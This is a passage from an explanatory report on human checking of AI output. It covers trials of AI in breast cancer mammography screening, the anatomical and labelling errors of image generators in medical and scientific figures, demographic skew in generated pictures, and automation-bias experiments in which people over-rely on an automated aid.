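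The trial did establish non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Gommers and colleagues had set the margin at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so they could narrowly rule out an increase that large. This is still a valuable result for a programme short of radiologists, which can drop the second radiologist's reading for most women, add AI, and be fairly confident that interval cancers won't rise by 20%.

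The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity didn't come from recalling more healthy women.

Sensitivity clearly improved, although interval cancers didn't clearly fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If most of those 75 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would be expected to fall further. Presumably many would otherwise have been found at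 the next screening round or later, and some perhaps never.

The expert panel is more optimistic. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous types in the AI group (for example, 43 that were not luminal A, against 59 in the comparison group), but they did not claim that the difference was real. The slow-growing cancers that only the AI found in the German study are a reason for caution, although that study was much smaller and tested a different arrangement. If AI is finding dangerous cancers early, later screening rounds should find fewer of them at an advanced stage, which would be better evidence than the size of the tumours found so far.

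MASAI can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, because she read every image and no group of women had theirs read by AI alone. The trial also introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects. An experiment with false AI advice, described in the section on why people stop checking, gives some reason to worry about showing radiologists the AI's opinion as they read.

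### AI as the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested AI as the second reader, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at the two London centres for whom they had more than three years of later records. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. They did the same for the decisions of the two original human readers, so that both versions went through the same process.

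Because the mammograms were old, the researchers knew which women the original readers had correctly recalled, which had later developed interval cancers, and which had cancers that the next screening round found three years later. They could check whether the AI would have caught the last two groups earlier:

| | One person and AI, before arbitration | One person and AI, after arbitration | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after arbitration |
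|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women cleared | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Cancers originally found at screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

The 100% for two people is true by definition, since it is measured against the cancers those same people found. Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two people. These figures are far below MASAI's because they also count cancers found at the next round, many of which no reader could have seen three years before.

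Arbitration prevented harm. Without it, nearly 12% of healthy women would have been recalled, instead of about 3%. A recall rate that high would frighten many women and soon use up the appointments for further tests.

But arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, a reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the interval cancers, twice as many as two human readers. After it, less than a tenth were still flagged, and the difference between the two arrangements was small. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had flagged for recall. Of these, 13 had cancers that the original readers had found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next round.

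The arbitrators also correctly cleared 2,307 healthy women whom the AI had flagged for recall, about 25 for each woman whose cancer they dismissed. By the method in the section on when a human check improves on the AI alone, their decisions did more good than harm unless dismissing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would say it is that much worse.

That comparison is too hard on the arbitrators, though, because the AI often flagged a woman who did have cancer but marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only wrong places. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot and clears the woman has judged that evidence correctly. If the arbitrator had recalled her, the follow-up tests might have focused on the wrong part of the breast and found nothing.

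The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in the other 48 women, and had marked nothing else in 24 of them. These 24 are the clearest cases of under-reliance, though even here the arbitrators may have had a reason. They could often compare the image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years usually looks harmless. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration with AI, and the arbitrators said the earlier images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of the cases. So the extra evidence that makes a human check useful also seems to have led arbitrators to dismiss some real cancers.

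The tool drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score for how suspicious each one was, so readers had little help in telling its good marks from its bad ones. Of the 8,732 cases that went to arbitration, 8,148 were false alarms in women without cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless.

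*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* found that another AI model also made wrong marks. Of 46 interval cancers, it marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. A study that only counts whether the AI flagged the right women will therefore overstate how many cancers the AI could help find. In the London data, the AI by itself flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked only 16% of the cancers themselves.

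Replacing the second reader with the tool cut the number of human readings by 46%, after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images the tool couldn't process, for example because they had breast implants. But arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall, and more than doubled at the one that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the centres would save 44% and 36% of their reading time. Sossavi and colleagues warn more generally that replacing a reader may simply shift the effort to arbitration.

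An important limitation is that the arbitrators were reviewing old cases, so no woman's care depended on their decisions. They also knew which opinion came from the AI. With real patients, they might recall more women to be safe. With more experience of the tool, they might learn which of its marks to believe, or they might equally learn to ignore the marks.

### Images that nobody reads

The Spanish AITIC trial went further and let the AI clear some women without any human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 31,301 women in Córdoba and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Under the AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The main difference is that in MASAI one radiologist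 still read the low-scoring examinations.

Giving up those readings could have put women at risk, but the trial had a paired design, in which the researchers applied both strategies to every woman's images. Two radiologists read each examination as usual, without AI, so they could still find a cancer the AI had missed. The design also made the comparison more precise, because both strategies were tested on the same cancers.

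The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. This was more than the 5% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and ordinary double reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were in the group the AI had classed as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them in routine use. The other 13, more than half of the cancers the AI strategy missed, must have been in images that two radiologists read with the AI's support and cleared.

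The low-risk group contained 19,917 women and 11 cancers, so a radiologist reading all of their images would need about 1,800 readings for each cancer, even if she missed none. Ordinary double reading in the same trial took about 316 readings for each cancer it found. This difference is the best argument for the filter, because radiologists could find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, for instance on shortening the wait for women the programme has recalled.

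However, eleven is a minimum, because it counts only the cancers that the ordinary readers found, and they probably missed others in the low-risk group. Some of those would later appear as interval cancers, but the paired design can't attribute them to either strategy. To protect the women, the trial treated them if either strategy found a cancer, so it couldn't compare the strategies on interval cancers, the outcome that MASAI treated as most important.

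The results also depended on the type of image. Among women who had ordinary digital mammograms, the number of cancers found rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same among women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a set of slices through the breast. Tomosynthesis images also contained 9 of the 11 unread cancers. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis could expect to do much less reading but shouldn't count on finding more cancers.

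The rise in recalls is also at odds with earlier research. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of AI triage and found that recalls fell by 11%. But 11 of the 13 studies in their review simulated AI on past examinations, which required assumptions about how radiologists would respond to the AI's marks. In Córdoba, radiologists saw the marks, which may be why they recalled more women.

### The dispute over replacing radiologists

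In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast about accuracy was not far off for the narrow task of reading screening mammograms. Warren and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that AI alone did as well as radiologists or better. But following his advice would have been harmful, because the UK now has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a shortfall expected to reach 40% by 2028, according to the same paper.

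The argument returned in 2026, when Mitchell Katz, who heads NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, favoured letting AI do the first reading alone. Radiologists including Mohammed Suhail objected. In an AI-only first read, a radiologist looks at an image only if the AI has flagged it, so the AI acts as the kind of filter the Spanish researchers tested.

AITIC supports Katz's side. The filter removed nearly two-thirds of the readings, and the strategy as a whole found more cancers than two radiologists did. The shortage of radiologists strengthens the case, since a woman who waits months for a result isn't getting the careful human reading that objectors assume. Katz's side can also point out that human readers in that trial missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, and that nobody proposes banning double reading because of those misses.

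But the trial doesn't fit American hospitals very well. In Córdoba, two radiologists read each flagged image, whereas American programmes normally have one radiologist per mammogram. An American hospital that adopted the filter would remove the only reader for low-risk women and leave one for the rest. The extra cancers in Córdoba came from images read by two radiologists with AI support, and a single radiologist might find fewer. To know whether the filter is worth adopting, New York would need a trial that compares having one radiologist read every mammogram against having one read only those the AI flags.

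The two sides also disagree about a trade-off that counting cancers can't settle. A hospital whose radiologists stop reading low-risk images accepts missing some cancers that a person would have seen, in exchange for finding others or saving time. This helps some women and harms others, and a woman whose visible tumour nobody looked at will have a strong complaint even if the programme did better on average. Law and custom currently favour her. DenseBreast-info, an American information site on breast screening, notes that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

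A compromise between these positions is to have one radiologist read the low-risk images, as MASAI did. This saves less reading, which fell by 44% in MASAI and 64% in AITIC, but it gives the radiologist a chance to find cancers like the 11 in Córdoba. It is uncertain whether one quick look at thousands of images, nearly all of them healthy, would catch such cancers, because most of the 11 were subtle and a reader who expects to find nothing may not look very hard. Neither trial tested this directly.

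### Other tools, other clinics and longer use

A hospital that buys an AI tool because of these trials should first check that it is the tool they tested. MASAI, AITIC and the German study of AI as a third reader all used version 1.7 of Transpara, so their agreement is little evidence of how competing tools perform. A new version of the same product can also perform differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on Norwegian screening images and found that the newer one gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. That is an improvement, but a threshold chosen for the older version may therefore send a different number of women to double reading under the newer one.

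An AI tool's accuracy can also depend on the X-ray machine. In the London study, the arrangement with AI did slightly worse than two human readers on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train the tool. That group included only 35 women with cancer, so the difference could be due to chance. But Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the British programme. Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which a manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI tool's performance, so a clinic could lose accuracy without changing its AI.

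Ordinary technical problems can keep the AI from reading images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study in Aberdeen in which an old coding error stopped the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. The tool did not read another 10% of examinations because they fell outside what it could handle. It still helped to find 11 additional cancers among the 10,889 women whose images it read. A programme that had dismissed its second readers would have struggled to find people to read the thousands of other images.

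Settings that work on old images may also need adjusting in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a deployment at 12 London sites where researchers switched the Google tool to a stricter threshold partway through, so that it would flag fewer healthy women. They could do this because human readers were still working alongside the tool and the team compared the two every week.

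The time between screenings also affects the results. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that Swedish women are invited every 18 months to two years, or yearly if they are at higher risk. British women wait three years. A cancer the AI misses therefore has longer to grow in Britain, and finding one early brings a larger benefit, so MASAI's rate of interval cancers can't simply be applied there.

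No trial has followed radiologists long enough to show how years of working with AI affect them. Women joined MASAI over 20 months and AITIC over 22. In that time, radiologists may still have been reading with skills and habits they had formed without AI. Radiologists who train in a programme where AI clears most images will see far fewer normal ones, and it is unclear how well they would judge the images AI does not clear. A study of colonoscopy, discussed in the section on what happens after the check is removed, suggests that this concern is serious.

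A British trial called EDITH should answer some of these questions. Researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). They will compare ordinary double reading with AI as the second reader, and with triage, in which one person reads low-risk images and two read high-risk ones. Each centre will use one randomly assigned AI tool, so the researchers can compare several tools on different machines. They will also record how readers behave, including how long they take, and how often the AI fails.

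At least one person will read every image in EDITH, so the trial won't test the filter that Katz and Suhail disagree about. Its limits are also stricter than those of the Spanish trial. EDITH allows at most 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women, while the AI strategy in Córdoba produced about 7.

The EDITH trial is running later than planned. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start in April 2025, but the trial received ethics approval only that November. The registry record, last edited the same month, lists the trial as recruiting but gives 1 May 2026 as the date of first enrolment, so it documents only a planned start. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and the main results on detection and recall will come after that. Counting interval cancers requires more than three years of follow-up, so those figures are unlikely before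 the end of 2031.

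## Text-to-image generators: a tool used in place of expertise

A woman who has a mammogram either has cancer or doesn't, so even if an AI tool wrongly clears her and no radiologist looks, her later medical records can reveal the mistake. A text-to-image generator invents its picture, and many requests, such as one for a cheerful bakery, have no single right answer. A diagram of the heart's valves can be wrong, but the person requesting it may be using the generator because she doesn't know what they look like, in which case she could easily miss an error.

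### From prompt to picture

Many generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by repeatedly removing noise, or random variation like the static on an old television. To train one, developers add a known amount of noise to millions of captioned pictures. They then adjust a neural network until it can estimate, from a noisy picture and its caption, what noise they added. When a user types a prompt, a typical system works like this:

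1. A text encoder, which is a network that has learned from large amounts of text, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The program generates random noise, usually in a compressed form much smaller than the final picture.
3. The network estimates how much of this is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes part of it. It repeats this step, often dozens of times. Broad shapes appear first and fine detail later.
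4. A decoder expands the result into a full-size picture.

Many systems strengthen the influence of the prompt by estimating the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt (*p*) and once without it (*u*). They then combine the two estimates:

estimate used = *u* + *g* × (*p* − *u*)

If *g* is 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. A higher *g* exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the prompt contains the word "rat", this pushes the picture towards features found in training images with that word in their captions, but the program never looks up the anatomy of a rat.

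Some newer systems work differently. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones, as a language model does with text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro handles the conversation with the user and passes the request to a separate image engine, Nano Banana Pro. The companies disclose little else about how these products work.

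The newer systems are much better at producing what people ask for. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for the earlier GPT Image 1. But all these generators learn mainly from example pictures, and a picture can closely resemble those examples while getting an important fact wrong.

### Why a polished picture can still be wrong

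Before image generators, a finely detailed drawing of a heart was some evidence that the artist knew about hearts, because few people could draw one convincingly without studying it. A generator can draw a correct valve and an invented one in equal detail, so detail no longer helps a reader tell them apart. The picture also doesn't indicate which parts are doubtful, whereas many screening tools give a radiologist a risk score or a mark, though an imperfect one.

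*Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* compared images from six generators with control images. Four generators matched the controls on detail and clarity, but all six scored significantly lower on anatomical accuracy. The most accurate, OpenAI's DALL-E, scored 2.00 for detail but only 0.80 for anatomy. A patient trying to understand her operation would have had little reason to doubt such a clear, detailed picture.

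Diagrams of research methods show a similar gap. In *PaperBanana* (2026), which set the score of human-made diagrams at 50, Nano Banana Pro scored 65.5 for appearance but 43.0 for faithfulness to the text it was illustrating. The paper's own system, which adds steps around the same generator, raised these scores to 72.1 and 45.8. Its overall score was 60.2, so a reader who saw only that number would think it had beaten the human illustrators, although its diagrams were less faithful than theirs.

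### The rat figure

AI-generated images can appear in a scientific journal even when their errors are obvious to anyone. On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article about the stem cells that produce sperm. The authors had disclosed that they made its figures with the image generator Midjourney. One figure showed a rat sitting upright, with four enormous testicles and a giant penis, and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". Another was supposed to explain a signalling pathway in cells, but its words and numbers were made up.

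Elisabeth Bik, who investigates manipulated images in research, wrote about the article two days later in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024). She thought neither the editor nor the two peer reviewers had looked at the figures at all. In *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), the publisher said instead that one reviewer had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes, but that the authors hadn't responded and the journal had published the article anyway. Its chief executive editor told Business Insider that the article had slipped through the checks that normally ensure authors address every comment.

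At least one person noticed the problem, but the objection didn't stop publication. The journal's process also left it unclear who was responsible for the figures. In comments to Vice, reproduced in Slashdot's *Scientific Journal Publishes AI-Generated Rat With Gigantic Penis*, the American reviewer said that he reviewed only the scientific aspects of a paper and that, since the paper had cited Midjourney, the decision about the figures was the publisher's. But anatomical errors, such as giving a rat four testicles, are surely a scientific matter in a paper on rat testes.

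Readers ridiculed the figures online, and Frontiers retracted the article within three days of publishing it. This check by readers worked because the errors were easy to see. Bik warned that if such botched pictures could pass peer review, more realistic ones probably already had.

### Errors that only an expert can see

A porencephalic cyst is a fluid-filled cavity in the brain. When researchers asked GPT-5 for a scan of a child with one, it produced a cavity that contained air. Most people would not notice the error, and a medical student might remember the picture.

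In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with Nano Banana Pro produce 220 scans of children. The scans were meant to show emergencies that radiologists particularly fear misdiagnosing, and normal features that resemble them. Eight paediatric radiologists judged whether each image was accurate enough for teaching. Only 19 images (8.6%) had the approval of more than half the radiologists. Several of Gemini's images showed rib-like structures around the brain.

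GPT-5 did better than Gemini, with 14 approved images to 5, but the paper gives two different P values for this comparison, one on each side of the usual threshold for significance. GPT-5 did best on images of skull fractures and bleeding around the brain, and at least seven of the eight radiologists approved seven of its images. The researchers kept each prompt to two sentences to imitate a trainee with no special skill in writing prompts. Better prompts, or a generator released since the researchers made the images in late 2025, might produce better results.

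Asking one expert may not be enough. Of GPT-5's 110 images, 59 won approval from at least one radiologist, but only 14 from a majority. A lecturer who showed an image to one colleague could therefore have had it approved even though most specialists would reject it.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested newer models on scientific illustrations. It gave nine generators written descriptions of 1,300 figures from Nature Portfolio journals and scored how many of the required elements they got right. These are the scores of the two best models, out of 1:

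| What the description required | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Text labels | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Relations between objects, such as arrows | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Layout | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The label score is strict, since a label with any wording error scored zero. But labels and arrows convey much of the meaning of a scientific figure, and an arrow that points from the wrong molecule can mislead a reader. More than half of the text elements in GPT Image 2's figures were additions with no basis in either the description or the original figure.

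AI models did the scoring in that test, which is a reason for caution. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of corneal transplant drawings in which human reviewers scored human-made drawings at 97.1% and those from two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%. ChatGPT-4o rated the AI drawings much more favourably than the reviewers did. A user who asks a chatbot to check a generated picture may therefore get false reassurance. The scorers in *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* had the advantage of comparing each figure with a list of elements that human experts had corrected, and the paper reports strong agreement with human judgements.

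Wang and colleagues found 15 studies that directly tested AI pictures of anatomy or medical conditions. In one, 33 health professionals judged 80.8% of DALL-E 3's pictures of normal and malformed hearts to be incorrect or fabricated. Many of the studies used generators that newer models have since surpassed, but two published in 2026 still found errors, which varied by model and body part, and recommended checking by an expert. In one of these, Gemini did best on complex structures, but accuracy fell as complexity increased.

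Newer generators have improved on some subjects. *GenExam* (2025), which tests generators on exam-style drawings, scored the correctness of their chemistry drawings at 0.46 out of 1 for GPT-Image-1, 0.75 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.86 for Nano Banana Pro. Well-known diagrams may be easier because the training data contain many good examples of them. A user who has seen a generator draw a textbook diagram correctly should be careful about trusting it to draw a rare disease.

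A picture that is unsuitable for teaching may still have other uses. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that Nano Banana's medical images captured clinically relevant differences in disease and anatomy, but also contained watermarks and unusual framing. The researchers wanted the images partly to train diagnostic software. One flawed image among thousands may do little damage to such software, and they could test the finished version on real scans. A student who learns a condition from one flawed image has neither protection.

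### What radiologists want from generated scans

Morrison, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*, asked medical professionals how they would use a generator built for their own field. Nine people (four radiologists, three trainees and two medical students) used MedSyn, which generates 3D chest CT scans from written descriptions. The researchers had also spoken briefly with six radiologists and a senior trainee, two of whom were among the nine.

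The participants saw many uses in teaching. A lecturer could generate examples of obscure conditions instead of searching archives for them. One trainee said it might take more than 200 real cases to see a single positive finding, whereas a generator could produce one on request. Others imagined preparing for a night on call by generating images of the emergencies they were most afraid of missing, or refreshing their memory of a disease they hadn't seen for years.

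They also found errors. A radiologist with more than 20 years of experience asked for a scan showing a severe form of pneumonia and noticed that the result also showed cancer that had spread to the bones. MedSyn's developers hadn't trained it on scans with contrast dye, which doctors inject to make some conditions visible. It couldn't produce such scans, but it still produced an image when asked for one.

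Less experienced participants were often unsure whether the condition they had asked for was in the picture. "Maybe this is what they wanted," said one trainee. A medical student who had asked for a tear in the aorta wondered whether she was seeing what was there or what she wanted to see. Most comments about mistakes came from the more experienced participants, so the people who would benefit most from extra teaching material were least able to tell whether it was correct.

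In the most worrying use, a trainee had described the fluid around a real patient's lung as a "small" effusion. She used MedSyn to generate a scan from that description, saw less fluid than in the patient's scan, and decided that "mild" might be a better word. Morrison and colleagues present this as a benefit, since radiologists use such words inconsistently and a common reference would help. But nobody had established that MedSyn depicted small effusions accurately. If trainees judge real scans against unchecked pictures, errors in the pictures could lead to errors in patients' reports.

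The study was small and didn't measure how accurate the scans were, so it can't show how often any of this would happen. Several participants wanted trainees to keep learning from real scans, whatever else they used. Morrison and colleagues suggest that software could highlight which part of an image corresponds to which words of the prompt. This would help a student find the requested condition, but might not alert her to a condition that wasn't in the prompt.

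### Why one picture can't reveal a stereotype

An expert can find an extra bone by examining a single picture closely, but she can't find a stereotype that way. Suppose that 40% of the people in an occupation are women, and a user asks for a picture of someone at work in it. A picture of a man wouldn't be wrong, because most people in that job are men. It would also be weak evidence of a skew, because a generator that matched the real proportions would produce a man 60% of the time, while a heavily skewed one might do so 95% of the time.

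Ten pictures are much better evidence. If each is an independent draw, the generator that matches the real proportions has a 0.6% chance of producing ten without a woman (0.6<sup>10</sup>). For the generator that produces women 5% of the time, the chance is 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>). The skewed generator is therefore about 100 times as likely to produce ten men in a row.

One woman among the ten shouldn't be reassuring, because the skewed generator has a 32% chance of producing exactly one, while the other has only a 4% chance.

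Most people who need a picture for a leaflet don't make ten, though, and would have no reason to count the men if they did. The skew is visible only to someone who collects the pictures, such as the company that runs the generator, an outside researcher, or a publisher reviewing a year's illustrations. An organisation could have a qualified person approve every picture and still publish hundreds with hardly any women.

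Researchers measured such patterns in earlier generators. *Easily accessible text-to-image generation amplifies demographic stereotypes at large scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary prompts about occupations, traits and objects led Stable Diffusion to produce stereotyped pictures, and that its pictures of occupations exaggerated real imbalances of gender and race. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that all three reflected the make-up of the US workforce to some extent but under-represented marginalised groups.

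Those results are out of date because companies have since replaced the models and changed how they handle prompts. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues still listed demographic bias among the faults that consistently appear in tests of general-purpose generators in medicine. But most of the tests in their review used older models and mainly covered anatomy, so they are a poor guide to how a current generator portrays engineers or nurses. An organisation that publishes many generated pictures would do better to generate a few hundred with its own typical prompts and count how often each demographic group appears.

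It would then have to decide what the count should be. Some people would want the pictures to match the current workforce, and others would want equal numbers of men and women so that children don't grow up thinking a job is closed to them. Anatomy doesn't raise this problem, because the fact that a heart has four valves doesn't depend on preference. Still, a generator that produces 5% women is far from both targets.

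### Illustrators who lose the work and those who use the tool

Using these tools in place of experts affects the experts themselves. Columbia University's *What Does It Mean to Be Creative in the Age of AI?* cites a July 2025 study by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, which found that freelancers in fields more exposed to generative AI, such as graphic design, had fewer contracts and lower earnings after the launch of tools like ChatGPT and DALL-E.

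This is evidence that some clients now buy less design work, but it doesn't show how often pictures are used without a trained designer seeing them. Some clients may generate pictures themselves. Others may hire fewer designers, each of whom uses AI to produce more. In the second case, a skilled person still judges every picture, even though some designers have lost their jobs.

Many professionals use generators alongside their own judgment. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia, says that AI excels at producing creative ideas but that people have to judge them, because AI can't evaluate whether its output is true or how others will perceive it. The architect David Benjamin uses AI to produce many options for projects such as factory layouts, but leaves the final choice to the people involved. At Columbia, the photographer Akira Kawahata stitched generated images of plants together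 with his own photographs of the same plants. A student, Francisco Javier Ramirez, contrasted clichéd AI images with real pictures of his Mexican Mormon family, which worked because he knew what the generator had got wrong.

These examples come from a university's account of its own staff and students, so they show what is possible but may not be typical. The people in them also had the skill before they used the tool. The section on what happens after the check is removed covers whether newcomers will acquire it.

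*Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selection AI-generated teaching images can require. The researchers wanted pictures of the eye for a class exercise, some correct and some with exactly one deliberate error for students to find. An ophthalmologist specified the errors, and Gemini 3.0 Pro generated 18 candidates. Two experts screened them separately and kept only 6. They rejected pictures with additional errors, for example, because students who identified one of those would have been marked wrong.

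Even these experts initially disagreed about 3 of the 18 pictures. The exercise didn't clearly improve students' test scores compared with labelling an ordinary diagram, although students without medical training enjoyed it more. It does show that a generator's mistakes can be useful in teaching if someone knows exactly what they are, but without the experts the pictures would have been a poor guide to the eye.

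A generator saves less if an expert has to reject two-thirds of its output. Generating another picture takes little effort, but the expert has to spend time checking it, and correcting a flawed picture may take longer than drawing a simple one from scratch. How often this is true probably depends on the subject. A designer can reject a bad poster background in a second, while an anatomist has to follow every blood vessel.

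### When nobody needs to check

Using a generator without an expert is harmless when its errors have minor consequences, as is the case for many pictures. If a café's menu has a generated drawing of a lemon tree with leaves of the wrong shape, a botanist may notice, but nobody will be misled about anything that matters to them. The same goes for birthday cards, pictures for a private game, and rough sketches that a designer will redraw.

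One can compare the cost of a check with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an expert charges £40 to check a picture, and 1 in 10 pictures contains an error that would cost £50 to fix after printing. Checking every picture would waste money, because each £40 check would prevent an average loss of £5. But if the picture shows patients where to inject insulin, a 1 in 10 chance of error is unacceptable, because an error could injure people.

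The office worker in the earlier example can't estimate the chance of errors she can't see, but she usually knows what readers will do with the picture, and that is often enough to decide whether it needs checking. She can use it if they will only glance at it, but someone who knows the subject should look first if they will learn from it, follow it, or take it as evidence that something happened. For example, a realistic picture of a flooded street can be harmless on the cover of a novel but seriously misleading in a charity appeal, even if every detail is plausible.

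When a picture does need checking, the cost is often modest because one check can serve many readers. A hospital that gives the same diagram to 5,000 patients needs an expert to approve it only once, whereas a screening programme needs a judgement on every woman's mammogram. If the expert's time cost £40, the hospital would pay less than a penny per patient.

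## Why people stop checking

Even a worthwhile check fails if the person doing it stops looking carefully. Carelessness is one cause, but experienced professionals who intend to check every output also miss errors. The tool's suggestion can change where they look and how much evidence they want before disagreeing with it.

### What can happen with one mammogram

Suppose an AI tool has cleared a mammogram that contains a faint tumour, and a radiologist then opens the image. Because she sees the tool's result before she has formed a view, she asks whether anything in the image contradicts it instead of asking what the image contains. Psychologists call the influence of a first piece of information on later judgement *anchoring*.

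The result also affects her search. The image has no marks to draw her eye to particular spots. She would normally keep looking until she was satisfied that she had seen everything, but she is satisfied sooner when the result is normal. If she stops before she reaches the tumour, she makes an omission error.

She may also find the tumour and still let the wrong result through. Agreeing with the tool takes one click, while disagreeing means examining the shadow again and perhaps defending her opinion to a colleague. Because the shadow is faint and a usually accurate tool didn't mark it, she may well decide it's nothing.

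A commission error can come about in much the same way. The tool marks a harmless shadow on another woman's image, and the radiologist starts by looking for reasons why it might be cancer. If the shadow is ambiguous, the radiologist can usually find some. Calling the woman back feels safer than dismissing the mark, because if the tool turned out to be right, the radiologist would find it hard to explain why she had overruled it.

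Most experiments record only the final answer, so they don't show whether someone reading a medical image never looked at the tumour or saw it but deferred to the AI.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment that Skitka described to NASA, in which 80 students used a flight simulator. According to its abstract, people without the automated aid did better than those with it. Aviation Today (2000) described the gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. In the NASA figures, though, the gap appears only on the events where the aid failed.

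People can evidently have a fairly low opinion of a tool and still do what it recommends. On average, the students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its recommendations were right, while the students guessed about 81% and 82%. Even so, 23% of them followed all six of its wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. They reported this after the session, so some may have been finding reasons for mistakes they had already made. Students with the aid were no better at their other work, tracking the target, than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

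Skitka then tested whether a colleague or a warning would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but one also flew and the other also solved arithmetic problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations.

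Some students were told they *must* verify every recommendation, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure clearly helped. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but they still missed as many events. Students may remember the warning when they see a recommendation, but they have no such reminder when the aid gives no alert.

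### Attention and the eye-tracking evidence

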